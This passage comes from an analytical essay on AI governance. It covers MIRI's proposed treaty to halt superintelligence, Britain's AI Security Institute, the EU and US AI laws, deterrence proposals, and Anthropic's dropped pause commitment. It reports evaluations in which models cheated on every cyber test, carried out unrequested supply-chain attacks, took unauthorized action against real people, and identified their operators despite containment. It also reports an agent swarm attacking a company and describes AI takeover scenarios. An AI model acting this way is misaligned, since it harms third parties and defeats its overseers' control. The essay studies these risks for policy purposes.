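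Plain speech may not be enough to transmit the knowledge. One reader, who put the chance of extinction below 20 percent while several people at MIRI put it above 80, complained that MIRI's arguments were informal and that it rarely predicted anything that would happen before extinction. Defenders replied that an endpoint is often easier to predict than the path to it, as with the climate in 2100. Another reader answered that a climate forecast for 2100 still has implications for 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. This is a problem for MIRI's strategy because officials who can't test its view have to decide whether to trust it, and its record includes Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that neural networks had lost.

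In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers. It argues that companies train AI systems rather than design them, that training gives these systems goals nobody chose, and that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The book proposes a treaty under which states would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

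Kraus found the case intriguing but not proven, partly because of how it treats institutions. In the book's story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world, there is no meaningful regulation, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Kraus thinks that visible trouble, such as lost jobs, scams and perhaps bioterrorism, would probably come before superintelligence, and that public alarm could push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says such a sweeping claim would need its own book.

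The claim also fits poorly with their own plan. A treaty needs governments to respond to an argument, and if they respond badly to disasters, it is hard to see why they would respond well to books. The best answer is probably that the cause of a disaster isn't obvious, so people who have never heard the argument will blame the wrong thing.

### The draft agreement

MIRI had meanwhile set up a team to work out what governments should do. In May 2025 the team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four futures. One resembles today's light regulation. In another, countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow each other down. In a third, somebody builds advanced AI and uses it to take unilateral control of AI development everywhere, which sounds much like a pivotal act. The team judged that the first three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and accepted only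 the fourth, an off switch followed by a halt to AI development.

In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) described what the halt could look like as a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The two would have to act together and then bring in everyone else, because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

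The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses. Computation serves as a stand-in for danger because nobody can predict what a new AI will be able to do before it exists.

| Computation used | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers hand over their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
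| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | A ban |

The ban would have covered the leading models of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the permitted compute, and 50 to 100 existing models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The ban would have let people keep using those models.

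Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a cheater with an undeclared cluster of that size would progress slowly. The authors think intelligence agencies could find any data center with 10,000 or more chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

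One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could therefore track new AI chips from the factory onward. Countries outside the agreement would normally get none. Under the proposal, Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

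Inspectors would check what the chips were doing with cameras, power readings and repeat runs of the work that operators declare. They could also restrict the cables between chips, because training a model needs far more traffic between chips than running one does. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the proposal, and its authors dislike it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes two years to train on 16 chips today would take about nine days in four years, and the limits on chips would be useless. States would therefore ban research that advances toward superintelligence and use interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers to monitor the people able to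 do it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

To enforce the halt, states would start with diplomacy and sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, they could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if nothing else worked.

A council of the United States and China would run all this, with room for more members. The council can adopt a new policy only if its members agree, and each member can veto the technical staff's decisions. The paper doesn't discuss what this means if the two governments fall out. The existing limits would stay in force, but an emergency tightening by the head of the technical body lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so one government could block a stricter limit even when a new algorithm made it necessary.

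The authors concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring, but think the present course is worse because it may leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

### What changed in 2026

MIRI (2026) published a summary of the agreement for general readers in May, and the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July. Scher and colleagues still wrote there that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but that the political will did not exist. They say the plan gets weaker with delay, because chips spread, algorithms improve, and a dangerous model, once trained, has to be controlled wherever it runs.

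There were signs of interest. The Center for AI Safety reported in late 2025 that 50,000 people had signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, which goes much further than the 2023 sentence did. MIRI reported in *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had ended a debate he hosted on AI by backing a treaty to ban superintelligence. That month Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI work so that society and alignment research could catch up, an option much closer to the off switch than to the halt.

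Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum in April on the existential threat of AI. He said "unequivocally" that the Senate had not seriously discussed it, more than two years after Schumer's question about p(doom). He was encouraged that countries had worked together on nuclear weapons and pandemics, though Soares would presumably not have cited pandemics as an example.

MIRI also adjusted its methods. In 2024 it had wanted to talk about extinction without diluting the message, and had said it would not invest in protests. Its new daily news service, AI StopWatch, also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will stay to read about extinction. Its June newsletter advertised a march in San Francisco. By the autumn MIRI was writing, under the heading "Meeting the moment", about a series of incidents involving rogue AI and about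 calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

### Whether a halt asks too much

The obvious objection to a halt is that it needs the kind of civilization MIRI says we don't have. Two rival powers would have to recognize a danger that has not yet killed anyone, give up a very profitable technology, let each other's inspectors into their data centers, and keep this up for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued against expecting this much of governments. The draft agreement is an attempt to write into law Yudkowsky's 2022 condition that hardware and software progress both stop everywhere.

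The advocates' main reply is that the other plans are worse, which is reasonable for someone who accepts their estimate of the danger. MIRI says its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. A commenter on *New report*, the LessWrong post announcing the draft, thought one had to believe a very strong version of the claim that current plans are doomed before giving up the alternative they favored.

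Scher and colleagues also argue that leaders would find the will if they understood the danger, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them too. Muehlhauser made nearly the same argument in 2013, as the first step in the case for trusting elites, but doubted it. James Miller's objection from that year still applies, because two armies that both understand the danger may hurry anyway if each expects the other to. The inspections are meant to remove that reason for hurrying. They let governments cooperate without trusting each other, which lowers the standard governments have to meet.

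A halt may also require less skill from governments than ordinary regulation, though much more political will. A regulator who licenses powerful AI has to judge which systems are safe, and the authors point out that nobody, including regulators, knows how to do that. An inspector who enforces a halt mostly has to find chips and count computing operations. If governments are clumsy but can be frightened into acting, a simple rule therefore suits them better.

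This reply works less well for maintaining the halt and for ending it. The paper notes that the nuclear treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb anyway. With superintelligence, one such failure could cause human extinction. A halt with a 2 percent chance of failing each year would have a 45 percent chance of failing within thirty years. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate would gladly accept those odds, and a halt that failed in its twentieth year would still have given researchers twenty years to work on alignment.

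Deciding when to end the halt requires more judgment than any other part of the agreement. The draft suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have succeeded for years and the field agrees that its methods work, but it leaves the details open. Critics on LessWrong complained that the agreement had no exit plan. One participant answered that a world able to deliberately set its pace could still choose a slow, careful restart later. That is true if the governments of that time are as careful as the ones that agreed to stop, and MIRI's own doubts about regulators are a reason not to count on that.

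## Building regulators and treaties on the expectation that governments can act

MIRI turned to governments after its other plans failed. Other researchers had assumed from the start that governments would have to act, and spent years preparing to advise them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out their case while he led the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

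Dafoe (2018) wrote in *AI Governance* that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the extreme risks of AI. Yudkowsky, who expects everybody to die even in a far more competent society, believes almost the opposite. They disagree partly about engineering. Dafoe thought safety might depend mostly on caution before anyone deploys a powerful system, and that developers give up caution when they race each other. If he is right, an institution that ends the race also solves much of the technical problem.

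He did not rule out unilateral action. In his agenda, he asks whether one of the racers could "stabilize" the world without risking catastrophe. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) mention two ways to prepare for a catastrophic failure of cooperation. One is to improve global governance bit by bit. The other, which is close to a pivotal act, is to prefer a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage it could use to stabilize the world if necessary.

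### How early research is supposed to pay off

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argued that research on this subject supplies "assets" that will help chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state decide well when they eventually face an important decision. Some of these assets are written answers to specific questions, but he guessed that about 80 percent of the value lies in researchers who understand the problem, have earned some authority and know the people in power.

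He predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because too much depends on details nobody can foresee. He still thought people should try to write one, because they could use what they learned when the time comes. His former centre, GovAI, likewise described much of the work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create lasting institutions.

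This account assumes that governments will learn when someone competent explains the danger, and will turn to the people who prepared rather than whoever is nearest. It also assumes that a crude early rule is worth having. Dafoe observed that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and only later produces strong institutions.

Dafoe's main example is a difficult one for his argument. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped Leo Szilard and others see that the world would need to control them. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer and other experts helped produce the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the most serious plan for doing so. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost scuttled the plan, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. The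 Soviet Union never accepted it. Dafoe concludes that the world needed more experts whom decision-makers trusted and would listen to. But some of the best experts were already close to the decision-makers, and a pessimist could conclude that rivalry between great powers defeats good advice.

Dafoe also explained why two people with the same opinion of governments might choose different work. Someone who expects a single AI to improve itself rapidly and overpower everyone should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Someone who expects many AI systems to spread through the economy, as electricity did, should care more about ministries, courts and armies, because these will shape the result. He gave both scenarios some weight and wanted a broad range of work.

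The field grew unevenly. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later review of its literature, found more organized work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. That is roughly what one would expect from people who doubted that early proposals would last.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government has run the clearest test of whether a state can learn quickly about AI. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce, and in June it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chairman. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the science ministry that began testing advanced models the same month. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

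By February 2024 the AI Security Institute had hired senior people from DeepMind and Oxford, added 23 researchers in about four months and started testing systems before their release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute tested more than 30 advanced models in two years. The government went from announcing a taskforce to examining unreleased models in less than a year, much faster than most of the institutions in the Covid debate moved when they had to prevent a harm instead of reacting to one.

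Parliament and ministers kept funding the institute through changes of prime minister. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the October budget gave it an additional £120 million and set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The institute also helps fund alignment research. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects from a coalition whose total funding had reached £27 million, several times what MIRI spent in 2020.

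Its findings have become more worrying. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that:

- GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.
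- Models cheated in every one of its evaluations of cyber capability.
- Leading open models, whose files anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.
- GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, in simulations, more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

The researchers also found that their limits on computing power had been low enough to affect the results. When they let agents use more, the agents solved harder tasks. Anyone who relied on the earlier scores had probably underestimated the systems.

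The institute then had an accident of its own. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed this, changed its security and published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Its staff had received some warning in April, when an open-source agent in a sealed test environment worked out, despite their precautions, which organization was running it and who the human operator was. Even a well-funded team of specialists looking for this kind of behaviour failed to contain it. The episode is some evidence that competent officials will not be enough, although the institute's prompt public account is what one would want from a competent institution.

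The institute has little power. It gets access to models through what it calls voluntary collaborations, including agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere. No British law entitles it to demand a model, inspect a company or stop a release. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and it won that year's election. In October 2026, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government was still "examining stronger legal protections".

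On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day.

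This is close to what Dafoe hoped for. Experts had spent three years preparing, and when the head of government wanted to understand the danger, he turned to them. He then created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and promised to seek an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his aims for the agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public confidence that people use AI for good. Yet he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, while acknowledging that the world could not wait for the summit.

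Britain has largely dealt with one of the causes of failure in *Inadequate Equilibria*, that knowledge does not reach the people who decide. It has done less about the fear that companies will move abroad if a country restrains them, and better laboratory measurements can't remove that fear.

### The laws on the books

The European Union has the strongest law for the most capable models, the AI Act of 2024. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on any that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The two main American state laws set a threshold ten times higher and apply most of their duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

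| Law | Main duties for the largest models | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026, older models by August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
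| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers need no approval before release, so these powers mostly apply after a model is in use. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. In California the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

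It is early to judge what these laws have done. By the end of November 2026, the Commission had been able to fine AI developers for four months. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, the first fines came about thirteen months after the main duties began. At that pace, the first AI fine would come around September 2027. The laws' most visible effect so far is that companies must write down how they will handle catastrophic risks and can be penalized for ignoring what they wrote.

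A bill can weaken between passage and signing, as one did in New York. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines by 90%, and left mainly a duty to disclose.

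Two California bills concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Legislators in other states have also worked on AI bills, including SB 315 in Illinois, and AI companies often cite this variety when they ask for a single federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court, so the American entries in the table may not last.

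None of these laws limits how powerful an AI may become. A company that tests its model, publishes its framework and reports its incidents can go on to build a superintelligence. The laws do give officials information they didn't have before, and in Europe a way to act on it.

### Regulation in place of a pivotal act

The August 2023 essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argued for much stronger rules. It started from Yudkowsky's point that one safe AI doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His answer was a pivotal act, but no leading laboratory or government seemed to be planning one. They were instead discussing how to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, which means regulation.

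The essay then argues that if the world must have rules that stop every careless actor from building a superintelligence, the same rules could stop careful actors too, and humanity could survive without anyone solving alignment. An aligned superintelligence might still cure diseases or make people rich, but without a pivotal act, the world would still need the rules. The essay therefore concludes that people who aim to prevent extinction should work on regulation first.

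A third possibility, which the essay considers unlikely, is that aligned AI systems could defend the world against misaligned ones. One reader argued that an aligned AI with a head start could build so much industry, perhaps in space, that a later rival would have no realistic chance of winning. It could also block engineered diseases with barriers and sterilization, and find software flaws before an attacker with fewer resources did. The same reader thought that doubt about misalignment was the biggest obstacle to drastic regulation, so research demonstrating the danger might be the best way to get such regulation. The reply was that the public already finds misalignment easy to believe and mainly doubts that AI will become powerful enough to matter.

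Another reader asked what kind of state could permanently guarantee that nobody builds an AGI. It would need to be more stable than any state so far, and a dictator could also use its surveillance. The response was that people would keep their democracies and freedoms, and that some industries would merely be unable to do some things they wanted to do. That is believable for a rule about large data centers, but less so once better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on a few chips, because enforcing the rule would then require watching a great many people.

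The essay is right that regulation could in principle achieve what a pivotal act would, with the advantage that voters and courts can have a say. But such regulation would have to cover everyone, everywhere, for as long as necessary. The European law applies only to models on the European market, and the American state laws mostly require disclosure. Anyone who relies on the essay's argument has to explain how governments would get from these laws to that kind of regulation, which would require a treaty.

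### What made the ozone treaty work

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 successfully curbed a global danger that a profitable industry was causing. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would deplete the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol.

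Under the original Montreal Protocol, rich countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews and allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without waiting for every country to ratify the change. In 1990 the members agreed to end production completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date up to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with nonmembers, so countries had little to gain by staying out. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

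The industry's position mattered a great deal. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986. It was one of the companies best placed to develop substitutes, and it could sell more of them if a treaty pushed everyone off the old gases. Governments also had good reason to act. The economist Scott Barrett cited an American government estimate that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, the estimated benefits would have been well over $1 trillion.

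Dafoe listed six conditions that he conjectured would make international cooperation on AI more likely. They can be checked against the ozone case:

| Condition | Ozone | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Yes, and the United States would have gained even by acting alone | Only if leaders come to believe the danger is existential |
| They otherwise trust each other | Partly. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed | Weak between the United States and China |
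| They agree on what counts as compliance | Yes, tonnes of named chemicals | Not yet. Computing power is a rough substitute for danger |
| Others can verify it easily | Yes, with few factories and traces in the air | Partly. Large data centers are visible, but new algorithms aren't |
| Being cheated does little immediate harm | Yes, the damage builds up slowly | Perhaps not, if a cheater could gain a decisive lead |
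| Cheating isn't very tempting | Mostly, because substitutes were affordable | It is, for both companies and armies |

In 2018 Dafoe thought that AI looked worse than other fields on the last four conditions. In his view it might do better on the first, because the danger of racing and the benefits of cooperating are both so large. He also counted the second in its favour, because China and the West were then on fairly good terms for potential arms-race rivals. That judgment looks weak now, although the two governments agreed in September 2026 to start talking about AI.

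The most useful lesson from the ozone case is about cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. Catching the violation late was tolerable because a few years of illegal gas only delayed the ozone layer's recovery. A few years of undetected work on superintelligence could be fatal, so an AI treaty would need inspectors who find cheats early. The draft agreement by MIRI's researchers would track chips for this purpose.

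People can change some conditions. Inspectors can get better at verifying compliance, and scientists can agree on what to measure. The British institute has worked on this since it opened. It coordinated an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and it belongs to a network of government institutes that compare testing methods. Dafoe described four possible international bodies, of increasing strength. The first would set safety standards, the second would also verify compliance and authorize sanctions, the third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would control the dangerous materials. The standards Britain promised to publish for the G20 belong to the first kind, which Dafoe thought almost certainly feasible.

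### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a plan that needs much less trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a great power will sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation between the United States and China.

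A state that feared a rival's AI project could begin with spying, then secretly degrade its training runs with cyberattacks. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make this threat stable. They propose that governments tell each other which steps would follow which provocations, and build the largest data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments could also let each other inspect projects to show that nobody was seeking domination. The plan includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening each country's own industry.

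The proposal falls between a governance strategy and a unilateral one, because governments carry it out but each acts without the others' consent. Unlike a treaty, it doesn't require governments to agree on anything, but it depends more on their intelligence services and their self-restraint.

A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but a decisive AI project might look like any other large data center, with thousands of AI agents improving their successors on ordinary hardware. A state would have to judge from the outside which project was about to go too far. If it struck too early, it might start a war over a harmless project, and if it waited, it might be too late. Sabotage also tends to delay a determined state rather than stop it. The Stuxnet virus wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. MIRI's governance team judged this kind of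 future unacceptably dangerous.

Supporters can answer that states will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, so clear rules are better. The threat might even help diplomacy, since a government that expects an attack on its best data centers has a reason to offer inspections instead. But deterrence would do little about a project that no foreign government recognizes as dangerous, because a rival's spies would have to notice a threat that the builders themselves may have missed.

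### Whether weak rules do harm

Some people who want strong controls oppose weak ones because they fear that a weak law would create false comfort. Politicians would say they had dealt with AI, companies would display their compliance, and the public would stop asking for more. MIRI objected to compromise out of a similar fear.

The history of arms control offers them some support. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, largely went away, and so did much of the protest. But the United States moved its tests underground and carried out about twice as many after the treaty as before. The biological weapons treaty did even less to restrain the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its program after signing.

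Defenders of weak rules reply that the alternative is usually no rule at all. In the discussion of Dafoe's essay, a reader recalled that Ford had once offered seat belts and a padded dashboard for $27, and that only 2 percent of buyers took them. With so little demand, companies would not have kept fitting belts for long. The defenders' best example is the ozone treaty, because its first version was also far too weak and its members fixed that within three years. The treaty let scientists brief governments regularly and gave governments a simple way to tighten the limits. The test ban had neither, so a weak rule probably does more good when the people who run it must regularly review the evidence and can act on it.

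The AI laws are mixed by that standard. The European Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk without a new act of parliament, and it will receive reports of serious incidents. California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year, but the legislature has to approve any changes. A disclosure law may also help just by producing documents that journalists and rivals can read. The certificates in the original SB 813 would have been riskier, since a developer could have used one as a defence in court even if the certifier had overlooked a danger.

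American seat belt rules took sixteen years to reach drivers, while the ozone negotiators went from a weak treaty to a ban in three. The directors of Britain's institute told Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". If they are right, weak rules help only if governments strengthen them about as fast as the ozone negotiators did.

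## Anthropic's choice between acting alone and asking for common rules

Governments may take years to strengthen their rules, and in the meantime the companies building the most powerful models have to decide for themselves how careful to be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its public position on this more than once since 2023, each time justifying it by what it expected competitors and governments to do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in 2013 that it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety.

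### Why a worried company builds AI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he had come to think the size of the danger depended on which safeguards developers used, how carefully they trained their models, and whether they would hold one back when something looked wrong. Many groups could build powerful AI, so staying out would leave those choices to others. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

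Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier. Amodei expects them to improve the rest of the industry, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques that a careful company publishes, and they have to match its good practices if those practices attract the best staff. The public can also oversee AI better if the company describes the risks honestly.

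Anthropic wants a lead so that others will copy it, whereas the plan MIRI described in 2017 was for an exceptional project to use its lead to stop everybody else. Anthropic's plan therefore depends less on the AI and more on competitors responding to its example.

Amodei says other companies do copy Anthropic's responsible practices. When recruits join because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of *Inadequate Equilibria*, this gives the decision-makers at those companies something to gain from adopting it. This is Amodei's own account, but there is independent evidence that others have copied Anthropic. Other leading companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these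 frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Amodei admits that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also "accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. That is hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast the others would have moved without Anthropic.

### The promise to pause

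Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of dangerous ability with the protections each would need. If a model was about to reach the next level and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

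The promise did not depend on any law or other company. It also settled the question before a promising model and impatient customers could influence the answer. But Anthropic set the levels, judged whether it met them, and could rewrite the policy.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level in its policy by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, the policy gave only general thresholds for the fourth level and lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy.

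Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the largest change. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It reasons that society cares about the total risk from all developers, and that if one paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

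The company gave other reasons to the press. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". These reasons rest on a judgment about civilizational adequacy, because Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop the promise if it had expected governments to restrain its competitors.

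Version 3.0 splits the old commitments into a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep the danger low. For AI that greatly speeds up AI research, Anthropic's own list includes keeping logs of all critical development work and publishing risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. The industry list is much harder to meet, because it would require a strong argument that even a hostile state could not steal the model and that even the company's chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to the industry list alone, but it promises to follow it where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

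### What a lone pause would achieve

The argument against pausing alone is strongest when put as arithmetic. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and stopped for a year, it would delay the frontier by at most three months, unless others also slowed down. Another company would lead for the remaining nine months, while Anthropic studied older models. If Anthropic were already behind, its pause would not delay the frontier at all.

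The calculation leaves out how others might react. If a leading company stopped because it couldn't make its next model safe, governments would have evidence that no essay can provide, with far less harm than an accident would cause. Soares would probably expect governments to ignore it. But according to Anthropic's own theory, competitors notice what it does, and the February argument depends on the assumption that they would not follow it into a pause.

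The two positions are compatible if competitors copy cheap practices and refuse expensive ones. A company can publish a safety framework and lose almost nothing, whereas a long pause could drive away its customers. But if competitors behave this way, the Race to the Top will not produce the most expensive precautions, which may matter most. Those would require a rule that binds everyone.

Anthropic seems to accept this. It writes that the best way to carry out its industry list is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Critics are less willing to accept it as an excuse. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The original promise was most useful for showing that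 a company could bind itself, so withdrawing it may have reduced the influence Anthropic wanted to protect.

### The three steps

In June 2026 Amodei asked for government powers well beyond disclosure. He wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He still thought governments were slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

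On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing the rate at which companies make AI more capable. Two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

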